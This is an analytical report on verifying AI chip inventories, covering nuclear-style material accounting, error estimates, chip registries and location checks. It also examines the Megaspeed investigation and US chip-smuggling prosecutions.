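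Chip failure rates vary so much that a state could exaggerate how many chips it has retired. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 would lose 450 a year. Heavier use may wear chips out faster. While Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had required a replacement, which is unlikely, the yearly rate would have been about 9 percent. A state with 100,000 chips could therefore plausibly claim several thousand failures a year. Inspectors could ask owners to keep failed chips until someone has read their serial numbers.

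The declared inventory and the recorded flows also have to cover the same territory. In November 2026, *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford 2026) relayed a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An analyst who compared Hong Kong's import records with a count of chips in mainland data centers would wrongly count all 600,000 as missing.

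Inspectors would also need a separate balance for each chip model. Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. If a smuggler replaced 1,000 B200s with 1,000 H100s, the total number of chips would stay the same, but the country would have lost more than half of the computing power those B200s provided.

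### How nuclear inspectors judge missing material

The IAEA calls the unexplained difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or liquid, the operator weighs batches, tests samples and estimates how much has stuck to the equipment. Each step adds error, so the difference is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything. Inspectors compare the difference with its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that measurement errors alone would produce.

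The IAEA expects the plutonium accounts at plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel to have a standard error of about 1 percent of the plutonium processed. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, that is about 80 kilograms. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so a thief could take enough for several bombs without causing a statistically clear gap. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and more frequent measurements.

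A large gap can also have an innocent explanation that takes time to find. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai plant had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, a shortfall of around 3 percent. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. Some of the plutonium had gone into waste, and some had probably never existed, because the expected amount came partly from calculations of what the reactor fuel should contain. A balance that calculates the number of imported chips from their price has a similar weakness, so some of the "missing" chips may never have entered the country.

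AI chips resemble the fuel assemblies at a nuclear power plant, which are solid, numbered objects. Inspectors count fuel assemblies instead of measuring them, and the count should match the records exactly. But a chip fits in a bag, emits nothing that a border detector would pick up, and may pass through several resellers, while a fuel assembly weighs hundreds of kilograms, gives off radiation and belongs to a licensed operator. Owners also retire chips after some years, whereas plutonium stays usable in weapons for much longer than any treaty is likely to last.

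Nuclear inspectors also have to prevent "borrowing", in which an operator fills a gap at one site with material from another. One remedy is to inspect several sites at the same time. Serial numbers would make borrowing harder for chip owners, but people can forge labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the chips by their printed numbers, then switching some of them on to confirm their identities using the cryptographic key inside each one.

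A chip agreement would also have to decide how many missing chips matter. The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold is based on how much material a bomb requires. No similar number exists for AI, because the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model depends on how long the developer is willing to wait and how efficient its methods are.

### Six thousand missing chips

Suppose a state starts the year with 100,000 chips. It imports 40,000, exports 5,000, retires 2,000 and makes none, so it should have 133,000. Inspectors count 127,000, which leaves 6,000 missing.

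The import figure in this invented example comes from customs values. The state imported $2.5 billion of goods under the codes for servers, and analysts think that AI servers made up 80 percent of this, at $50,000 per chip:

$2.5 billion × 0.80 ÷ $50,000 = 40,000 chips

If the estimated AI share has a standard error of 8 percent of its value, and the price has one of 6 percent, the combined error is 10 percent (the square root of 8² + 6²). The import figure therefore has a standard error of 4,000 chips. The inspectors opened only a sample of the racks, so their count has an error of its own, 1,300 chips. Together:

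√(4,000² + 1,300²) ≈ 4,200

The gap of 6,000 is 1.4 standard errors. An honest state would show a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of diversion.

If sellers supplied serial numbers for all the imports, nobody would have to estimate how many chips $2.5 billion had bought. The only remaining error would be in the count, and the same gap would be 4.6 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

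The table assumes that inspectors set the alarm so that an honest state triggers it 5 percent of the time, which puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors.

| | Imports inferred from dollar values | Imports listed by serial number |
|---|---|---|
| Combined standard error | 4,200 chips | 1,300 chips |
| Gap of 6,000, in standard errors | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Smallest gap that triggers the alarm | 6,900 chips | 2,100 chips |
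| Chance of detecting a real loss of 6,000 | 41% | 99.9% |
| Real loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time | 13,800 chips | 4,300 chips |

With dollar values, the measured gap of 6,000 chips would not trigger the alarm, because it is below the threshold of 6,900. If 6,000 chips were actually missing, there would be a 41 percent chance that errors in the estimates would push the measured gap above that threshold.

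These figures hold only if the opening stock is exact. If it came from an equally uncertain count a year earlier, the error with serial numbers would rise from 1,300 to about 1,800, and the chance of detection would fall to 95 percent, still more than twice the chance with dollar values.

Slow diversion widens the difference between the two methods. Suppose smugglers take 2,000 chips a year for three years and inspectors balance the whole period at the end. With serial numbers, the error is still 1,300 and the chance of detection is still 99.9 percent. With dollar values, import errors accumulate over the three years and the chance falls to 21 percent. It falls to about 13 percent if analysts make the same mistake about prices every year, because the errors are then all in the same direction. Getting the sellers' serial numbers would help more than buying better price data.

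Serial numbers do not help detect chips that never entered the records. If a state secretly bought 6,000 chips and kept them at an undeclared site, its declared inventory would still match the recorded flows.

### Epoch AI's estimates of national shares

The closest thing to a public record of chip flows is the AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database that Epoch AI released in October 2026 and updated in November. It combines customs records from around the world with domestic production data to estimate which countries the chips ended up in. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18 percent or so went to all other countries.

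Any such estimate has to convert money into a number of chips, as the invented example did. Epoch AI does something similar for Nvidia and AMD in a separate database of chip sales. According to its *Methodology*, it divides each company's reported revenue among chip types, then uses average prices to convert revenue into chip counts. Nvidia has disclosed more about its total sales than most chip designers have, but Epoch says its own estimates often have significant uncertainty.

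Estimates of national shares are less sensitive to price errors than estimates of chip counts. If an analyst assumes a price that is 10 percent too high everywhere, the estimate for every country falls by the same proportion and the shares do not change. The error cancels out only if countries pay similar prices for a similar mix of chips. An inspector testing a declaration of 127,000 chips would also have to convert the share into a chip count first.

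The total that the percentages apply to is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April the organization found its database of chip owners had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had added around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent of the estimated world total. That implies a total of roughly 20 million, so one percentage point would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If the invented state's 133,000 chips were all H100s, they would be less than 1 percent of the total, so an error that hardly affects the American share could be larger than that state's whole inventory.

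Chips that cross several borders are also harder to count. A processor may go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to a data center in Texas, so an analyst has to subtract Mexico's exports from its imports to estimate how many chips stayed there. That estimate is only as accurate as the export records. For example, an analyst who used Malaysia's figures would conclude that the $3.2 billion of servers that only China recorded had stayed in Malaysia, while China's figures would place them in China.

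In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk draws up a rough balance from outside the country by adding legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips that Chinese companies can use remotely. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk expects its figure to be right only to within a factor of ten, so the two estimates could easily agree by luck. The total also includes machines abroad, so it isn't an inventory of chips in China.

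For comparison, Epoch AI said in April that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Remote access may explain part of the difference. If China declared 1.8 million chips, neither estimate would be precise enough to contradict it.

### Following individual chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) includes customs data analysis among ten methods for detecting unauthorized training or data centers. It groups this analysis with satellite imagery and other methods that need little or no access to the suspected state. Customs data is attractive mainly because trading partners can supply it even if the suspected state refuses. In the inventory balance, it provides the import term, with all the uncertainty of the dollar-value case.

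*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, considers a chain of custody for chips. The foundry would record each chip, and every later holder would record receiving it and passing it on, until it reached a declared data center. These records would supply the serial numbers that customs values lack. They would also show who last held a missing chip, which the balance alone can't do. The system would work best for chips tracked from the factory, because the history of the millions already sold would be hard to reconstruct.

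Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), considers how inspectors could check that a state has not diverted its declared chips to secret sites. He concludes that, with enough preparation, verification would be about as manageable as it is in nuclear arms control. He recommends starting early with an incomplete system and giving inspectors the authority to close gaps later. Early records would be especially useful for chips, because every chip sold before the system starts makes the opening stock more uncertain.

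Avellar and Grunewald propose measures that they think the United States could introduce in about a year. One is document tracing, which they rate as low in effectiveness. Another is a chip registry, in which BIS would record the serial number and owner of each controlled chip. The registry is the most useful of their proposals for an inventory balance. It should ideally include reexports from other countries, although they acknowledge that some foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate.

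With a good registry, inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If 6,000 of 133,000 registered chips are missing, each random choice has a 4.5 percent chance of landing on one of them. After 65 choices, the chance of having selected at least one missing chip is 95 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.045)⁶⁵ ≈ 0.95

Finding one apparently missing chip would not prove diversion, because registries contain mistakes. If 1 percent of an honest state's entries were wrong, a sample of 65 would turn up at least one such chip almost half the time. A sample of about 450 would be more informative, because it should turn up four or five mistakes in either state, plus about 20 missing chips in the invented one. It would also estimate the stock with a standard error of roughly 1,300, the same as in the worked example.

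Inspectors could visit the data centers to find the selected chips, but Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send them in. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald rate these requests as highly effective and propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

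That rating seems somewhat generous. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than a day, so a smuggler could bring a requested chip back in time and send it from a local courier's office. The Chinese buyer would have to agree to take it out of a working server, but with 65 requests in the invented state, smugglers would need to retrieve only about three. A shorter deadline would make this harder but would also catch more honest owners. In some newer Nvidia systems, several chips share one board, so an owner might have to remove the whole board to return one chip.

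On-site inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald also rate as high, avoid the courier problem but cost more. Inspectors can learn from a visit even without a list of serial numbers. If records suggest that a company received tens of thousands of chips but its building has room for only a few thousand, they have good reason to investigate.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip that is running and connected to a network can also help prove where it is. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

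maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds, it is within 800 kilometers of that server. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, because a signal would take at least 38 milliseconds to get there and back. The method is much worse at telling neighboring countries apart. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, so the delay could not show which country's inventory the chip belonged in.

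Avellar and Grunewald report that an early version has worked on H100 chips. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also say an owner could cheat by slowing the replies to hide a chip's location, using unusually fast connections to make it seem closer, or taking control of one of the trusted servers. Slow replies would at least leave the location unproven, which an inspector could follow up. Fast connections help most if the system allows a lot of extra time for ordinary internet delays. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would need 25 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shanghai and back.

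Location checks would add a more frequent count to the balance. Suppose the invented state's registry lists 133,000 chips and 125,000 of them respond from within range during one week. Inspectors would have a list of the 8,000 chips that did not respond. If they found 2,000 of these switched off in warehouses, 6,000 would still be missing, but the inspectors would know their serial numbers and last owners. They could learn this without opening racks at every data center.

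The checks work only when the chips are switched on, so they cannot follow chips in a shipping crate or a warehouse. They would not have detected the 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport before someone installed them. A state may also refuse to let its chips answer foreign servers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking or remote-control features, which Nvidia denied. Under a treaty, the parties would probably have to agree on who ran the servers that the chips answered and what else the software could do.

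### The Chip Security Act

US policymakers increasingly favor location checks (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Congressional leaders later agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to consent, did so in early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act was not yet law then, because Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

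The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Chip Security Act as requiring chipmakers to track their processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The committee's text is more flexible. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also count as a security mechanism, and that the Commerce Department would choose among the options. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

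Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Announced visits are weaker, as she says, but a regular inventory would still give BIS the count of chips it now lacks, including chips that are switched off. Signal checks and inventories would work better together, because the checks could show which data centers to visit without notice.

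In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Standard reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own location-tracking technology. The announcement makes it harder to argue that the basic method is impossible, but it does not show that the method would withstand a determined smuggler.

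The committee's text covers chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country, but it does not clearly cover chips already abroad that stay with the same owner. Inspectors would still have to count those chips for the opening stock.

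## The Megaspeed case: chips imported against chips counted

Journalists and US officials have tried to account for the AI chips of one company, Megaspeed, though nobody has yet done this for a whole country. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm whose owners C4ADS tried to identify, rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Customs records show that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips sold to Megaspeed, and its staff had seen only a few thousand of the newest ones in data centers.

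### Where the figures came from

Bloomberg took the import figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that the company Big Trade Data had compiled. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays Bloomberg's December 2025 report, puts the imports' value at $4.6 billion or more since Megaspeed's launch in 2023. Over half of the chips were Blackwells, then Nvidia's newest line. The average is about $34,000 per chip, a normal price, so the total value is consistent with the number of chips.

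These records list some products by name, but analysts still have to work out how many chips the hardware contains. Bloomberg counted 17,544 GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, among the November 2025 imports. A full GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so this would be 243 racks with 48 chips left over. Some of the hardware may have arrived as loose rack parts.

US officials received Nvidia's lower count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found this count was 50,000 chips short. If Bloomberg compared it with the customs total, Nvidia had counted about 86,000.

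| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 136,000 chips | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, from customs records | Where the chips went afterwards; imports into other countries |
| About 86,000 chips | Sales through Nvidia's hardware partners, by Nvidia's count | Sales by other firms; where the chips are |
| A few thousand Blackwells | Chips that Nvidia's staff saw in data centers | Chips in warehouses and at sites they did not visit |
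| $13.3 billion | Deals in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 | Which deals led to deliveries |

Reuters reported the $13.3 billion in December 2026. It cannot be compared with the $4.6 billion of imports, because it combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). It includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* adds that the documents do not show hardware going to China.

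### Why Nvidia's count was lower

Storage cannot explain why Nvidia counted fewer chips than customs did. A chip in a warehouse has still been sold, so it belongs in a count of sales.

Timing might explain part of the difference. US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. If Nvidia counted the chips soon afterwards, its count would not have included the 17,544 that arrived in November, about a third of the missing 50,000.

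The customs total may also be too high. If Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries would have recorded an import, and the same chips would count twice unless analysts removed the transfer. A server that went abroad for repair and came back could also appear twice. Random errors are a less likely explanation, because even a 10 percent error in the customs total would be only 13,600 chips.

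Megaspeed may also have bought chips from resellers other than the partners Nvidia asked. In that case both figures could be right, but Nvidia would have lost track of more than a third of the chips that its largest customer in Southeast Asia had bought. A chip registry built only on the sales records of Nvidia and its partners would have the same gap.

### Chips that Nvidia did not see in data centers

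Storage is a much better explanation for why Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. A company that buys this quickly may not have a data center ready. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored chips made up the difference.

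More than 68,000 of the imported chips were Blackwells. Subtracting the November delivery and the few thousand that Nvidia saw leaves roughly 45,000. If each could have earned $2 an hour in rent, storing them for six months would have cost Megaspeed about $390 million in lost income. That is a reason to ask for warehouse records, though Megaspeed could still have stored the chips, since they would earn nothing without a building and electricity.

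Inspectors could also have asked data center operators about power. In racks of 72, those 45,000 chips would draw roughly 80 megawatts, which a landlord would notice. When Bloomberg contacted the operators, two of the eight that Nvidia said it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. The operators may have known the tenant by another name, because a subsidiary called Speedmatrix rents the Malaysian space. The hardware may also have moved before they answered.

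Some chips could be at sites that Nvidia did not visit. The Straits Times reports that Megaspeed has subsidiaries in Thailand, Australia and the United States as well as Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed could also have resold chips to other companies in the region, and a sale inside Malaysia would leave no customs entry.

Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix an export permit, which has been required since July 2025. Any chips Speedmatrix exported lawfully must therefore have left Malaysia before then, which was possible because most of the chips had arrived by mid-May.

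In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia because of doubts about how many chips it had bought. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. US officials worried that someone would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. The boxes were consistent with both a plan to re-export the chips and a data center still under construction, so one inspection could not settle the question. A second visit could have distinguished between the two if the official had recorded the serial numbers during the first.

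### Imports after the sales stop

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. The 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arrived five months later. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the ban.

Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. Replacements are unlikely to account for the November delivery, partly because a GB300 isn't a spare part for an older server. Also, even at a failure rate of 9 percent a year, the high figure implied by Meta's training of Llama 3, the roughly 118,000 chips Megaspeed had imported earlier would need about 10,700 replacements in a whole year.

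A third party may have supplied the chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, reports that Megaspeed's internal records include an $804 million order for GB300 hardware from a supplier linked to Inspur, the blacklisted Chinese server maker. The order is worth only 2 percent more than the GB300 imports recorded in November. Similar values alone don't prove that both records describe the same goods, but if they do, investigators could use the order to identify the seller.

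Megaspeed had bought from such a supplier before. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used trade records from ImportGenius, another data company, to examine nearly $2 billion of purchases by its Malaysian subsidiary. Most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company under American sanctions.

Nvidia's statements about the ban are also hard to reconcile. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. It is unclear why Nvidia would have asked this if it had already stopped all sales in June.

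The imports show that new chips reached Megaspeed despite the ban, but not that any were diverted. The rules then in force required a US license for the imports if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, and officials are still investigating who owns it.

### Evidence from Shanghai

Some Nvidia hardware reached a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes loan documents that Chinese companies filed with regulators. One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, which says it is a Megaspeed service provider, had pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. In 2024, Megaspeed had shown investors a rendering of the same Shanghai project as its largest data center, without naming the country.

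Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis" but gave the code for processing units, 8471.50, and a price of $264,108 each. That price is far too high for a storage chassis but normal for a server with Nvidia's older Hopper chips, so a program that compared descriptions with prices should have flagged the entry. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units, or around 330 chips if each unit held eight.

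These documents show that restricted chips were, or very probably were, in Shanghai, and they identify who received them. They do not name Megaspeed as the sender, and Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the chips. The quantities are also small, since a rack of 72 chips and a shipment of 330 would together be less than 1 percent of a gap of 50,000.

The Information, a technology news site, has made the much larger claim that a network of companies moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, according to Outlook India. The article linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network but did not attribute all the chips to them. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

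Customs records make it unlikely that Megaspeed's recorded imports supplied most of those chips. The alleged shipments were H100s, H200s and some A100s, all older than Blackwell. Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, so even if it had sent all of them to China, they would make up at most 28 percent of the 240,000. The alleged shipments also don't explain where the Blackwells went.

### The inquiry and the replies

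The Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. According to MeriTalk's summary, Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents carried out a check at Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

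The June visit could not have been a full count if the agents went only to Singapore, because the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. The joint statement announced no charges but promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026).

Six days later, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the blacklist that the Affiliates Rule would extend to subsidiaries. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes Commerce's reason, a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, and notes that Commerce did not say in the listing rule that diversion had occurred. The government could list Megaspeed on that basis, but a prosecutor would have to prove that someone broke the law.

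Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to NDTV Profit, the company says that inspections by US authorities, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of violations, and that it is considering legal action over reports it calls misleading. Even if that is accurate, finding no violation at one site does not establish where the rest of the chips are. Malaysia's trade ministry is still working with customs to find out whether any were re-exported.

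Nvidia long said it had found no diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer, and its board is now investigating chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Huang Le. No independent count has been published.

Jensen Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he wanted to investigate the recent reports, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he had told members of the House two days earlier that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That admission was about smuggling in general and did not identify Megaspeed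 as the source.

At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said that he had counted every Megaspeed chip. She cited reports of chips in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But nobody has publicly traced those chips to Megaspeed, and even if someone did, Nvidia might have counted them correctly before they left.

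### What serial numbers would have settled

With serial numbers, investigators could have compared lists of individual chips instead of totals. They would have needed lists from the server makers, the import documents and the inspectors. A chip that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia would have appeared twice under the same number, so they could have removed the duplicate. If a chip was on the import list but missing from Nvidia's count, they could have traced it to the server maker that bought it, and then to the reseller.

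The inspectors could also have tested Nvidia's assurances by asking to see a small random sample of the chips. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were missing, ten serial numbers chosen at random would include at least one missing chip 99 percent of the time. A random sample of 100 would estimate the missing share to within about 10 percentage points. The test would work whether the chips were in a warehouse or a data center, as long as Megaspeed produced the ones the inspectors asked for.

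Bloomberg entered the serial number of the rack in Shanghai into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had made it, and which model it was. Bloomberg then asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack, but the company declined to answer. Gigabyte later traced a Blackwell rack from Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, apparently the same one. Shanghai Kezhan's filings also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, but without serial numbers, so nobody outside the companies involved can easily trace them.

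A rack's number does not identify the 72 chips inside. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes smuggling cases in which people removed the chips from servers after an inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to check the individual chips. Even if they traced a chip in China back to Megaspeed, prosecutors would still need evidence of who sent it there and what they knew.

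## Smuggling prosecutions and estimates of the total

US authorities have announced no charges over Megaspeed's chips, but they have prosecuted other buyers and brokers. The court papers describe which records were false and often how investigators found out. The main cases began with tips, worried compliance staff and officers who stopped a shipment, and none seems to have begun with a statistical comparison of trade records. These cases also supply much of the evidence for estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved to China in total.

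### Operation Gatekeeper

In October 2024 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, began buying restricted Nvidia chips from Lenovo through his company, Hao Global. The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court records. Hsu paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, each holding up to eight chips. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier flew the chips from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

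Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user for his next order, 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. BIS detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025. The network then began using warehouses around New York, where workers covered the Nvidia labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't appear to exist.

*Criminal Complaint* (2025), signed by BIS agent O'Neill, accuses Fanyue Gong of running the relabeling. According to the complaint, a New York shipping firm then began filing export declarations on March 12 for "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". The firm left the export control number blank, stated that no license was required, and gave the final destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport.

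BIS can read these filings, but agents found the warehouse through a tip they received on May 10, apparently from someone who came forward voluntarily. An undercover agent watched the relabeling two days later, and BIS then removed more than $30 million of goods. According to The Wire China, the smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips. They sent a team to inspect the chips and paid a $1 million ransom into an account that the government controlled.

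The export filings contained several clues two months before the tip:

- The exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.
- The contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.
- The declared destination was a freight facility, which has no use for adapters.

A program could have checked all of these. None is conclusive, because small firms rent shared offices and most American exports need no license, but few honest exporters would match all three. A more revealing bill of lading from the same week in March listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" adapter groups. If these were baseboards at the price Hsu paid Lenovo, they were worth about $4.3 million.

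Payments could have raised suspicion even earlier. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* alleges that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, although he told Lenovo that his customers were elsewhere. Neither Lenovo, which had his statements about the users, nor the banks, which had records of the transfers, could easily compare the two. Some of the money also came through front companies, which would have made its origin harder to see.

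Hao Global was still collecting chips from Lenovo on March 14, weeks after BIS detained its shipment in Atlanta. A warning to Lenovo might have stopped those sales, but it might also have alerted the rest of the network. An agency may therefore reasonably keep quiet while it investigates.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Gong pleaded not guilty, as did Benlin Yuan, whom prosecutors accuse of organizing the inspection team. Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million, but many never left the country. Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts 1,776 that reached China.

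### Super Micro's customer in Southeast Asia

The largest case concerns Super Micro servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege the company was a front for buyers in China. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, whose shippers repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

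Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts well before the indictment of March 2026. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the staff paused shipments and started audits as the orders grew. The defendants allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

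The auditors could have checked the leases against electricity use, as inspectors could have done for Megaspeed. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, and running them all would take more than 100 megawatts. Low consumption would have given the auditors good reason to open the boxes and switch some servers on, though it would not have proved diversion.

Auditors visited the warehouses, but prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled them with thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly used some of these for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, security cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who compared those stickers with Super Micro's sales list might have found that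 every number matched.

National trade statistics might also have shown signs of the scheme. Quartz (2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as OBON, a company in Thailand. If that is right, and Chinese importers declared the servers honestly, China's recorded server imports from Thailand should have jumped in the spring of 2025 without a matching rise in Thai exports. Servers worth $510 million delivered in a few weeks would show up in monthly figures, unless they passed through Hong Kong or both sides mislabeled them. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Alibaba was among the final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused Alibaba or OBON of wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro.

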